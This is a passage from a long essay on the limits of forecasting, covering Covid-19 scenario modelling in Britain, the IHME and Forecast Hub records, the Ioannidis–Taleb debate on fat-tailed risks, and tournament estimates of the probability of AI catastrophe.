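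The sociologist Robert Dingwall called the modellers' approach an "unquestioning response to the brief". Medley rejected this at the Science and Technology Committee. He said his colleagues were unpaid academics who could model whatever they liked, but it made no sense to model things that decision-makers had no interest in. He also said the worst thing for him would be if the government asked afterwards why nobody had warned it that things could get so bad. That is a good reason to include bad outcomes, but not to leave out mild ones, because ministers also needed to know how likely it was that restrictions would be unnecessary.

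The government's requests had been a problem since the start of the pandemic. Ferguson complained that in 2020 SAGE had little idea what ministers were trying to achieve. He thinks SAGE might have recommended suppression a little sooner if ministers had said at the outset that the health service must not be overwhelmed. According to openDemocracy, Medley likewise told the Inquiry that the government had not explained what it would count as success.

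MPs were surprised to learn that Medley's group gave no probabilities with its scenarios. He explained that there had been no time to survey experts about Omicron's severity, and that nobody knew what the government would decide or how the public would react. He also feared that ministers would consider only the scenario that modellers called most likely. He compared the scenarios to the illustrations for a savings plan, which show returns at several interest rates with no indication of which rate to expect.

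A modeller can estimate the chance of more than 600 deaths a day under Plan B without knowing whether the government will keep it, so uncertainty about policy isn't a good reason to withhold a probability. A better reason is that nobody had shown much skill at predicting how people would behave.

The committee's chair, Greg Clark, replied that ministers still had to decide, and that an educated guess was better than an uneducated one. Medley thought the modellers' guesses might be 10% better than other people's, but acknowledged that nobody had tested this. Both his group and the Danish one had named a most likely scenario the previous September and been wrong, and the Danes then stopped naming one. But one failure is little evidence of a forecaster's skill. If the groups had recorded a probability with every set of scenarios, they could have found out whether their guesses were useful.

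Ministers found a forecast elsewhere. Before the cabinet met on 20 December, Ali told the Education Secretary, Nadhim Zahawi, that the most likely result was the best-case scenario or something better. He based this on how people had behaved in earlier waves and on what doctors in South Africa had told him. The cabinet imposed no new restrictions, and Ali turned out to be right. This is only one case, although he had published his prediction in advance. It also shows that declining to give a probability does not stop ministers from acting on one, because they may get it informally from somebody whose record they have not checked.

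### Whether a projection can be wrong

Critics complain that a projection with false assumptions can never be wrong. In elementary logic, an "if–then" statement counts as true whenever the "if" part is false. Once Britain had locked down, nothing could refute the claim that 510,000 people would have died if nobody had responded, and the same would have been true of a claim of 5 million deaths.

The modellers can reply that the evidence supports one of these claims much better than the other. Killing 5 million people in Britain would have required a death rate many times higher than the one doctors observed. Similarly, engineers can say that a bridge would collapse under a 100-tonne lorry without driving one across it, because they have tested the steel.

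Epidemic models are hard to test. In his statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Ferguson noted that no two epidemics are identical, so modellers always have to estimate some quantities afresh. They can score forecasts within weeks and use the results to improve later ones, but they can't do this with scenarios. SAGE's modelling group relied mainly on comparing models from independent teams, nearly always three or more. Such comparisons can expose a programming error or an unusual assumption, but not a mistake that every team makes, such as assuming that people won't change their behaviour.

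A projection is therefore wrong if it doesn't follow from its assumptions, or if the assumptions come true and the projected outcome does not. A sound projection can still mislead people about what is likely to happen. Anyone who presents one alone, calls it plausible or uses it to set a policy is implying a forecast, and should say how likely the assumptions are.

Readers who are given only one projection have nothing else to plan with. Calling it plausible implies that its chance is not negligible, even with a disclaimer. The Cabinet Office's *Reasonable worst-case planning scenario, 29 March 2020* (2020) warned readers not to treat its figures as a forecast of the most likely outcome. But officials also advised the government to plan for that scenario, which makes sense only if it was likely enough to justify the expense.

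A minister who bases a policy on a projection implicitly assigns it a minimum probability, just as a farmer who pays to protect a crop does with frost. If restrictions would cost £2 billion, and would prevent £40 billion of harm in the worst case but do no good otherwise, a minister who imposes them is treating the worst case as at least 5% likely.

By this rule, Ferguson and colleagues did not forecast 510,000 deaths, because they presented that figure alongside others and called the scenario unlikely. A newspaper that printed the figure alone did imply a forecast. But Ferguson and colleagues also used their projections to reject mitigation, so they implied that mitigation would probably overwhelm hospitals. Projected demand was eight times capacity, so that conclusion would have held even if the model had overstated demand fivefold.

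Medley's group published a range for a policy that was already in force, so readers could reasonably expect the death toll to fall inside it. The actual toll was lower, which counts against the range even though the assumption about behaviour also proved wrong. Medley told MPs that reality should ideally be worse than the best case, but that this time it was not.

Few newspapers made these distinctions. The Institute for Government's *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding* rejected the charge that modellers had deliberately exaggerated the threat from Omicron. It found that parts of the media, and sometimes government spokespeople, had presented worst-case scenarios as predictions.

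### The Inquiry and its own projection

The Inquiry published its findings on these decisions in November 2025. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, praised SAGE's advice but criticised how the government commissioned it. She also reported that SAGE's modellers and its behavioural scientists had no links with each other at first, and that similar divisions reappeared in the 2022 mpox outbreak. Closer links might have helped with the modellers' assumptions about behaviour, although behavioural scientists may not have been able to predict behaviour either.

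In her statement on the report, Hallett said that ministers' claims to be "following the science" gave the false impression that scientists alone were making the decisions. Some of the scientists received abuse and threats as a result. She called for governments to set clear objectives and plan for several scenarios, and in March 2026 the UK government broadly accepted her recommendations. Ferguson had similarly asked for plans covering a range of severities, which officials would narrow down as data came in.

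Hallett thought governments had been lucky with Omicron, because they had no detailed plans for a variant that could escape immunity, and the result would have been disastrous if it had been as severe as earlier variants. Nelson, by contrast, argued in The Spectator's *How did we get so close to lockdown last Christmas* that the country had nearly locked down because of scenarios that bore no resemblance to reality. The mild outcome doesn't show who was right, because a risk can be serious even if it doesn't materialise.

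The Inquiry's best-known figure was itself a projection about an alternative past. Hallett said the evidence suggested that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* used the stronger wording "Modelling shows". The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* said simply that the delay had "led to" 23,000 more deaths.

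Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two longstanding critics of lockdowns, accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as fact. According to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, the 23,000 figure came from Ferguson's team, which compared a lockdown on 16 March with the actual one on 23 March. Nobody can observe what would have happened if lockdown had begun earlier. Hallett's statement gave no range, and she used the figure to judge ministers' actions, so its assumptions needed explaining, like those of any other projection used that way.

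A rough calculation shows how much depends on those assumptions. Suppose deaths in the first wave were proportional to infections when lockdown began. If infections were still doubling every four days, they would have more than tripled in the extra week, and locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 70% of the deaths. A reduction of 48% implies that infections slightly less than doubled that week. That is possible, because the government had already advised people on 16 March to avoid social contact, and many did. An earlier lockdown would very probably have saved lives, because fewer people would have been infected when it began, but the number saved depends on how much people had changed their behaviour before the law required it.

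## Point forecasts of a pandemic's toll

Britain's modellers mostly gave ministers scenarios, but in the United States the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington gave a forecast. In late March 2020 it predicted that about 81,000 Americans would die of COVID-19 over the next four months, with a 95% range of 38,000 to 162,000. Strictly, this was also a projection, because it assumed that every state would soon adopt and maintain strict social distancing, but IHME presented it as what it expected to happen.

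### Fitting a curve to deaths

IHME's first model did not simulate infections. It fitted an S-shaped curve to each state's reported deaths:

*D*(*t*) = (*p*/2) × [1 + erf(*k*(*t* − *b*))]

Here *D*(*t*) is total deaths by day *t*, *p* is the final toll, *b* is the day daily deaths peak, and *k* sets how sharply they rise and fall. The error function, erf, gives the running total under a bell curve, so the model's daily deaths follow that shape. In March most states had too few deaths to show when they would peak, so IHME relied heavily on Wuhan, where deaths had already peaked under a very strict lockdown.

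A bell curve is symmetrical, so a state with 5,000 deaths by its peak must end with 10,000. After the peak, daily deaths also fall by a larger fraction each day. If they halve in the first ten days, they fall to a sixteenth of the peak after 20 days and to less than a five-hundredth after 30. Real epidemics seldom end like that. If each infected person infects 0.9 others, deaths fall by about a tenth with each round of infection, and that fraction doesn't grow.

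Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's response, showed IHME's curves at a press briefing on 31 March, alongside an official range of 100,000 to 240,000 deaths. On 8 April IHME cut its forecast to about 60,000 deaths by early August, with a range of 31,000 to 127,000. On 20 April President Trump said the country was heading for 50,000 or 60,000. The count passed 60,000 before the end of April. In early May IHME added a model of transmission and more than doubled its forecast. By early August the count had passed 150,000, which was just inside the original range but above the April range, which was based on more data.

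The short-range forecasts were poor too. *A case study in model failure*, by Chin, Samia and colleagues, examined four models' predictions of daily deaths in New York state between 25 March and 5 June 2020, including IHME's. Only 10.2% of the predictions came within 10% of the death count used by that model's makers. This is a strict test because daily counts are noisy. Even a forecaster who knew that the true average was 100 deaths a day would come that close only about two-thirds of the time, but 10.2% is still far lower.

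The ranges should have allowed for the noise, but only one model's 95% ranges contained roughly the right share of outcomes. That model made its first prediction on 16 April, too late to affect the early decisions. In an earlier study of IHME's forecasts for all the states, several of the same researchers found that the next day's deaths fell outside the 95% range as much as 70% of the time. IHME's estimates of how many intensive care beds New York would need were accurate only once the wave was receding.

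### Ioannidis's explanation

In June 2020 John Ioannidis and Nassim Taleb, two well-known critics of these forecasts, debated why the forecasts had failed. Ioannidis is a Stanford epidemiologist known for criticising weak medical research, and Taleb is a former options trader who writes about rare events. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), the organisers asked both whether forecasting for COVID-19 had failed, and published their answers at the same time. Both answered that it had, but for almost opposite reasons.

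Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner argued in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020) that forecasting was necessary but modellers had done it badly. Early data had exaggerated how deadly the virus was. Many models assumed that everybody was equally likely to meet and infect everybody else, which overstates how many people catch a disease. Small errors in exponents caused large errors in the forecasts. Modellers could also adjust their inputs until the output matched what colleagues expected, and the most extreme forecasts got the most publicity.

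Ioannidis and colleagues then argued that the forecasting errors did harm. New York's governor had heard that the state might need 140,000 hospital beds and 40,000 intensive care beds. On 10 April, COVID-19 patients filled 18,569 hospital beds and 4,908 intensive care beds. To free beds for the expected wave, hospitals postponed cancer treatment and sent infected patients to nursing homes, where the virus killed many residents. The researchers proposed better data, full probability distributions instead of point forecasts, models that also count the harm from restrictions, and constant checks of forecasts against results.

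Some of the failures they list are stronger examples than others. A model from Massachusetts General Hospital had projected that more than 23,000 people could die within a month of Georgia's reopening, and 896 did. That is a serious error, even for a worst case. But they also listed the forecast by Ashish Jha of Harvard that the United States would pass 200,000 deaths in September, on the grounds that daily deaths had since fallen. The country passed 200,000 on 22 September. Some of their older examples were the upper ends of ranges, such as the 65,000 deaths that officials said swine flu might cause in Britain, where it killed 457. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, pointed out that upper bounds will generally turn out too high. He also thought it unfair to treat IHME's model as typical of serious work.

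Ioannidis had made forecasts of his own. On 17 March, in the medical news outlet STAT, he calculated that about 10,000 Americans would die if 1% of the population caught the virus and 0.3% of those infected died. He says this was the low end of a range that ran up to 50 million deaths and showed how little anyone knew. Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair* makes the same defence, which is reasonable, although a 1% infection rate was a very optimistic assumption for a new virus with nothing to stop it.

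On 9 April CNN and the *Washington Post* quoted Ioannidis's forecast that COVID-19 would cause fewer than 40,000 deaths in the United States that season. The count passed 40,000 within two weeks and 116,000 by 23 June. Ioannidis and colleagues left the forecast out of the first version of their essay, and Gelman criticised the omission. The longer version, dated 25 June, includes what Ioannidis calls "a fool's confession". He wrote that he had spent most of the interview explaining that the data were poor, but when the journalist sent him the quotation to approve, he "sadly behaved like an expert and endorsed it". He added that "journalists and the public want certainty, even when there is no certainty".

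He also gave technical reasons for the error, such as delays in reporting deaths and the unexpected scale of the disaster in nursing homes. But his first explanation is the most useful here, because it shows that a scientist who had argued publicly for a month that nobody had the data to make a forecast still made one when a journalist wanted it.

### Taleb's explanation

Taleb thought that even a correct forecast would have been a mistake. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, set out the full argument, which has four main steps:

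1. Pandemic deaths are fat-tailed. Cirillo and Taleb had studied 72 pandemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, and estimated that the tail exponent, which is lower for fatter tails, was below 1.
2. With an exponent of 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, so the average of past tolls never settles down. With an exponent slightly above 1, it settles far too slowly to be useful.
3. A single figure for the toll therefore says almost nothing about the risk, even if it happens to come true.
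4. Stopping a contagious disease early is cheap compared with the worst outcomes, and greater uncertainty makes those outcomes more of a concern. Governments should act without waiting for a forecast.

The mathematics behind the second step is short. The simplest fat-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution. With a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent *a*, the chance that a quantity *X* exceeds *x* is

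P(*X* > *x*) = *x*^(−*a*)

If *a* is greater than 1, the mean is *a*/(*a* − 1). If *a* is 1 or less, the mean is infinite.

| Tail exponent *a* | Median | Chance of exceeding 100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.10% | 3 |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.63% | 11 |
| 1.05 | 1.9 | 0.79% | 21 |

Lowering the exponent from 1.1 to 1.05 barely changes the median but nearly doubles the mean. Nobody can estimate the exponent that precisely from historical data. With 72 observations from a perfect Pareto distribution whose true exponent is 1.1, the standard error is about 0.13, so an estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0.84 and 1.36. The mean is 3.8 if the exponent is 1.36 and infinite if it is 0.84.

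Averaging the record directly doesn't help. When the exponent *a* is 1.1, half of the mean comes from outcomes more than 1,000 times the minimum, and only about one event in 2,000 is that large. A record of 72 events will probably contain none of them, so its average will usually be far too low. Taleb and colleagues calculate that with an exponent of about 1.13, estimating the mean would take 10¹⁴ observations to match the reliability of 30 observations from a bell curve.

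A pandemic can't kill more people than there are, so its mean toll must be finite, and Taleb and colleagues call the risk only "apparently" infinite. But the mean is still hard to estimate. Suppose the minimum toll is 1,000 deaths and any toll above 8 billion counts as 8 billion. The mean is then about 9,000 deaths if the exponent *a* is 1.1, 17,000 if it is 1, 40,000 if it is 0.9 and 390,000 if it is 0.7. A difference of 0.2 in the exponent changes the mean at least fourfold, and much of the mean still comes from catastrophes that have never happened.

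In one of their two replies to the mathematics, Ioannidis and colleagues called the attack on point forecasts a straw man, arguing that serious modellers use whole distributions. IHME published ranges, and Ferguson and colleagues did so for some of their results. But presidents and newspapers quoted the single figures, and Ioannidis himself had given CNN a single upper limit.

Their other reply was that the 72 pandemics were a biased sample. Records survive mainly for the worst outbreaks, and thousands of others that killed more than 1,000 people may have gone unrecorded. In the list Cirillo and Taleb used, the first epidemic to start in sub-Saharan Africa is HIV/AIDS, dated to 1920. Taleb and colleagues answered that the method is designed to use only extremes, and that nine random selections of 30 pandemics from the 72 gave similar exponents.

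Taleb's side has the stronger argument about the shape of the tail. In a Pareto distribution the exponent is the same above any threshold, so leaving out small outbreaks doesn't affect it. But leaving them out does affect the estimate of how often an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, which an official facing a new virus needs to know. Drawing random samples from the 72 outbreaks can't correct for those missing from the dataset.

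### Whether precaution needs a forecast

Taleb's fourth step is the most practical because it would let governments do without a point forecast of the toll. He compares early action to wearing a seat belt or buying fire insurance, which people buy without waiting for evidence of a fire.

Ioannidis and colleagues answered that insurance makes sense only at a reasonable price, and that a long lockdown could be like paying more to insure a house than the house is worth. They argued that planners who consider extreme outcomes for the virus should also consider extreme outcomes for the restrictions. Their example was an estimate that prolonged lockdowns might cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths by 2025. That estimate itself came from an epidemic model, so it has the weaknesses they had just described.

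The two sides were closer on policy than their tone suggests. Ioannidis had said in interviews in March 2020 that strict measures were justified while so little was known. Taleb and colleagues favoured border quarantines, masks and limits on large gatherings, and described lockdowns as a consequence of failing to do those things early. Their main disagreement was over whether better data should change the policy. Ioannidis thought governments could drop the extreme forecasts once scientists had measured how deadly the virus was. Taleb and colleagues replied that new knowledge might change the scale of a pandemic but not the shape of its tail, and that viruses mutate.

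Ioannidis has the stronger case here. The record of 72 pandemics is a suitable basis for forecasting a disease only when nothing else is known about it. By June 2020 researchers knew that COVID-19 killed roughly 1% or less of the people it infected, so unless it mutated, it could not kill more than about 3.3 million Americans. That limit was 28 times the toll at the time, which left plenty of uncertainty, but it ruled out most of the outcomes that make the mean of the historical distribution so unstable.

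Deciding whether to take a precaution also requires a rough probability, as it did with the farmer's frost protection. An early quarantine that costs $1 billion and has a one in ten chance of stopping a $1 trillion pandemic is worth imposing if the chance of a pandemic is above 1%. An official can make that decision without a forecast of the death toll, but needs some reason to think that the chance is nearer 5% than 0.001%. Without such a reason, the official could justify closing the borders over every unexplained cluster of pneumonia.

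Tetlock later argued with two colleagues that probabilities from forecasting tournaments can help to flag such risks. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, replied that the chance of passing a threshold says little about the expected loss beyond it. For a threshold *K*, the expected loss from outcomes above it is

*K* × P(*X* > *K*) + ∫ P(*X* > *x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* to infinity

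The first term is the threshold multiplied by the probability of exceeding it. The second covers the damage beyond the threshold and can be much larger when the tail is fat. For example, two forecasters may both give a 1% chance of more than 100,000 deaths. If one believes the tail exponent is 1.5 and the other 1.1, the first expects an average of 300,000 deaths when the toll passes that threshold, and the second expects 1.1 million.

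A threshold probability doesn't fully describe a risk, but it can be enough for some decisions, such as whether to build a reserve hospital that will be needed only above a certain number of patients. Forecasters can also give probabilities for several thresholds. The harder problem is that a tournament can't show whether forecasters are accurate at the highest thresholds, because events that large almost never happen.

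### Growth rates and the horizon

Taleb and colleagues also explain how ordinary uncertainty about an epidemic's growth can produce a fat tail. If infections grow by 10% a day, they multiply about 300 times in 60 days. At 12% they multiply about 900 times. A forecaster who uses the middle rate, 11%, will predict that they multiply 524 times, but the average of the outcomes at 10% and 12% is about 600. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore raises the expected toll as well as widening the range.

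In one special case the result is exactly a Pareto distribution. Suppose that the daily growth rate is constant but unknown, and that the forecaster's uncertainty about it follows an exponential distribution with mean *m*. After *t* days, the number of infections, as a multiple of the starting number, has a tail exponent of

*a* = 1/(*mt*)

If *m* is 5% a day, the exponent is 2 after ten days and the mean is 2. After 20 days the exponent is 1 and the mean is infinite. The formula overstates the mean, because no virus can grow at an unlimited rate and epidemics slow down when people become frightened or immune. Still, it shows why the same epidemic could be forecastable a week or two ahead but not a season ahead, which was the range of IHME's forecast for early August.

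### The Forecast Hub

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub made it possible to check a much larger set of forecasts. A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set it up in April 2020 with the CDC, the American government's public health agency. The Hub accepted forecasts from anyone who submitted them in a standard form, and by May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Each week its staff combined the current forecasts into one, called the ensemble, by taking the median of the models' predicted values at each quantile.

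The Hub scored forecasts with the weighted interval score, which adds the width of a forecast's ranges to a penalty for outcomes outside them, so lower scores are better. The baseline repeated the latest week's figure, with a range based on past weekly changes.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. The ensemble, which combined forecasts from individual models, had 39% less error than the baseline, and 90% of its 95% ranges contained the true figure. It was rarely the best model for a given week and state, but it was the most consistently good. Nine of the 27 models other than the baseline did no better than the baseline. IHME had replaced its original curve by then, and its later model had 21% less error than the baseline,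 but only 59% of its 95% ranges contained the true figure.

Errors grew with the horizon. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those one week ahead, and the two teams that forecast every state 20 weeks ahead had 2.9 to 4 times as much error at that horizon as at one week. But more models beat the baseline at four weeks (19) than at one week (11), because the baseline got worse even faster. *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts* (Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues, 2021) similarly found that no team outperformed a simple benchmark for deaths one week ahead, while some did at three and four weeks.

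The likely reason is that people die some weeks after they test positive, so this month's cases contain information about next month's deaths that last week's deaths do not. Case forecasters have no such advance signal and did much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts. Only seven teams' models beat the baseline for states, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* similarly reports that about two-thirds of case models failed to beat the assumption that nothing would change.

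Forecasts of both deaths and cases failed most at turning points. Forecasters predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. For cases, fewer than half of the 95% ranges contained the actual number during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when hospital managers most needed to know what was coming.

Forecasts of turning points are also hard to judge fairly. A forecaster who predicts a surge every week will look accurate if evaluators examine only the weeks before surges, so Cramer and colleagues warn against ranking models on those weeks alone. But the Hub's ensemble failed for many weeks in a row in several separate waves, which is too often to blame on bad luck.

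### How the Hub withdrew its forecasts

In September 2021 the Hub stopped including some of these forecasts in its official ensemble. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), including Hub leaders, explained the decision in a public post. On 6 September the Hub cut case forecasts from four weeks ahead to two. By 27 September it was publishing case forecasts only one week ahead and hospital admission forecasts only 14 days ahead, instead of 28. It continued to publish death forecasts up to four weeks ahead.

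| Forecast | Horizon | Share of 95% ranges containing the outcome | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, cases and hospital admissions | 1 week | 89% to 92% | Kept |
| Deaths | 4 weeks | 88% | Kept |
| Cases | 3 and 4 weeks | Below 80% | Withdrawn |

Even four weeks ahead, the ensemble's case forecasts had beaten the baseline on average, but they could look accurate for months and then fail badly for weeks on end. These long failures, more than average accuracy, were the main reason Reich and colleagues withdrew forecasts. They settled on an informal rule that a forecast was fit to publish only if it never had more than three consecutive weeks in which fewer than half of its 95% ranges contained the outcome. Nearly all of the forecasts they withdrew had broken this rule.

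They admitted that they had chosen the rule after looking at the results, which is a weakness because people who do this can set the cutoff wherever they like. The decision also came late. In November 2020, fewer than half of the ensemble's 95% ranges for cases had contained the actual number even one week ahead, and the public went on receiving four-week forecasts for another ten months.

They could have kept publishing with wider ranges. Reich and colleagues were considering such adjustments, but warned that the ranges might become too wide to inform decisions. They also had no better model to switch to. LNQ-ens1 had outperformed the ensemble at forecasting cases for many weeks, but its makers stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so nobody knows whether it would have continued to do so.

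The CDC decided for itself which forecasts to publish, and in some weeks it might still post case forecasts up to four weeks ahead. It stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, as Omicron spread. Lopez and colleagues report that in the last set, reported cases fell outside the 95% range in most places at every horizon.

The Hub is a rare example of an institution declining to give forecasts that people wanted. This was easier for its leaders than for the officers in Arrow's story because they had scored every forecast by target and horizon, so they could withdraw only the bad ones. They were also academics who wanted to find out what was predictable, and a negative result counted as an achievement. They kept generating the longer-range forecasts in a separate research file so they could restore them if the record improved, but said they would first want to see the forecasts succeed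 both as another wave rose and as it fell.

### AI methods

AI has since improved on the Hub's methods over similar horizons. In September 2025, researchers at Google described a system in which a language model writes a forecasting program, runs it, scores the result and rewrites the code. The system repeats this many times, building on the most promising versions. The researchers tested it on forecasting weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in American states and territories up to about a month ahead, the successor to the Hub's original task. It produced 14 programs that scored better than the official ensemble, some by combining ideas from models that human teams had submitted.

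Another approach uses the language model as the forecaster. PandemicLLM, published in 2025 by a team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins and Duke, uses text about public health policies and new variants alongside figures for cases and hospital patients. For each state, it predicts the trend in hospital admissions one and three weeks ahead as one of five categories, from a substantial fall to a substantial rise. It did better than existing models in a test covering 50 states and 19 months. Text about a new variant could especially help the model predict turning points, since the news often arrives before the numbers change.

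The researchers ran both tests after the outbreaks they covered, which makes the task easier in ways that are hard to measure. Health departments revise their figures for weeks, so a forecaster working in real time sees worse data. A language model may also have learned from its training text how a wave turned out. Submitting forecasts before the outcome is known, as the Hub's teams did, removes both problems.

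What these systems forecast matters more than how well they score. Google's programs and PandemicLLM forecast the next few weeks of a disease for which hospitals already had years of counts. General-purpose AI forecasters answer a wider range of questions, but they are also scored mostly on events that resolve within months. A good record on next month's hospital admissions is evidence about other forecasts of that kind, but it would not justify a point forecast of how many people the next new virus will kill, because there are no past counts to learn from and most of the expected toll may come from outcomes that nobody has seen.

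## Probabilities for events without precedent: AI catastrophe and AI progress

Journalists and officials often ask for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which people who work on AI safety call "p(doom)". Unlike COVID-19 forecasters, who could learn from each week's results, people who estimate this probability have no results to learn from.

Institutions want a probability of AI catastrophe partly because expensive policies depend on it. Suppose a safety rule would cost $500 billion and cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. With a probability, officials can also compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and journalists don't have to explain a long argument. Words such as "serious possibility" are a poor substitute, as the intelligence analyst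 Sherman Kent found.

### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt to estimate such probabilities is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, with Tetlock among the organisers. In March 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had conceded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The organisers therefore rewarded persuasive arguments and, on long-range questions, also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

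The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on various risks. They made forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. "Extinction" meant AI reducing the human population below 5,000.

| Outcome caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
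| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |

Estimates varied widely around the medians. For extinction by 2100, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more, and another quarter gave figures close to zero.

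The mix of participants may have affected the results. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes these risks seriously. About half of the experts also dropped out.

The wording of the question may matter even more. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect the tournament's participants less, since they were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view. But even if the effect were a thousand times smaller for them, their estimates would still differ by a factor of a thousand.

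Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that few participants on either side changed their minds in four months of discussion. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they won't soon be proved wrong. Some participants blamed the format, which relied on slow comment threads among mostly anonymous teammates.

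A second study makes the format a less likely explanation. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the study in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. The researchers also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might settle the dispute. They expected the best one to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

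Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a broader set of AI disasters over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%, so much of their disagreement was about when things might go wrong.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore all these figures. They accept that a one-off event can have a probability, and they don't object to researchers or companies estimating the probability of an AI existential catastrophe. But they say a government must justify its restrictions to the people it restricts, and they see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

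The most common way to estimate a probability is to look at similar cases, as car insurers do with past accidents. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for an AI catastrophe. None of these is much help in estimating how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers can estimate how often large impacts occur by extrapolating from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Physicists can estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers use the number of computations in a human brain to estimate when AI will match humans, but their assumptions are much less certain than those behind the asteroid estimates,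 and they don't address whether people would lose control of AI.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. A good record might support it, but few people would believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year. The tournament's results support this objection. By late 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on them and their estimates of long-term risks. Those estimates do correlate with reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted others' answers. The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores had a median of only 0.088% for extinction. But superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to each other,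 so their scores may not reflect better judgement about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials know how to use such a number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of 15% and called herself a techno-optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label.

A reader of their essay pointed out that a forecast of an asteroid impact can leave out human action, but a forecast of AI catastrophe can't, because people build AI and companies work on controlling it as they go. An estimate of 0.38% therefore includes a guess about how much companies and governments will do to prevent a disaster. If a minister took the low figure as a reason to do less, the figure would no longer apply. The death tolls in the pandemic scenarios came with an explicit assumption about policy, which a p(doom) usually lacks.

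### How a track record can hide errors about rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that even a long record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G answer separate sets of questions, and the true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same, except that it gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so F is the better forecaster. How many questions would each have to answer for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score?

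Write ε for G's minimum, which is 0.01 here. With the Brier score, the reasoning goes like this:

1. G differs from F only when the true probability *p* is below ε, which is true of a fraction ε of the questions.
2. On one of those questions, G's expected score is worse than F's by (ε − *p*)². For values of *p* between 0 and ε, this averages ε²/3.
3. Over all the questions, G's average score is therefore worse by ε³/3, or about 0.0000003.
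4. Luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.2 in either direction. Averaging over *N* questions reduces this to 0.2/√*N*, so *N* has to be around a trillion before F's advantage reliably shows.

The logarithmic score is more sensitive to errors about rare events, but it would still take at least a hundred million questions.

These numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 questions would be enough. Around 1,000 of those would have a true probability below 1%. G's forecasts would imply that about 10 of these 1,000 events would happen, but only about 5 would. A tournament of only such rare events could therefore show that G overestimates their probability with about 1,000 questions.

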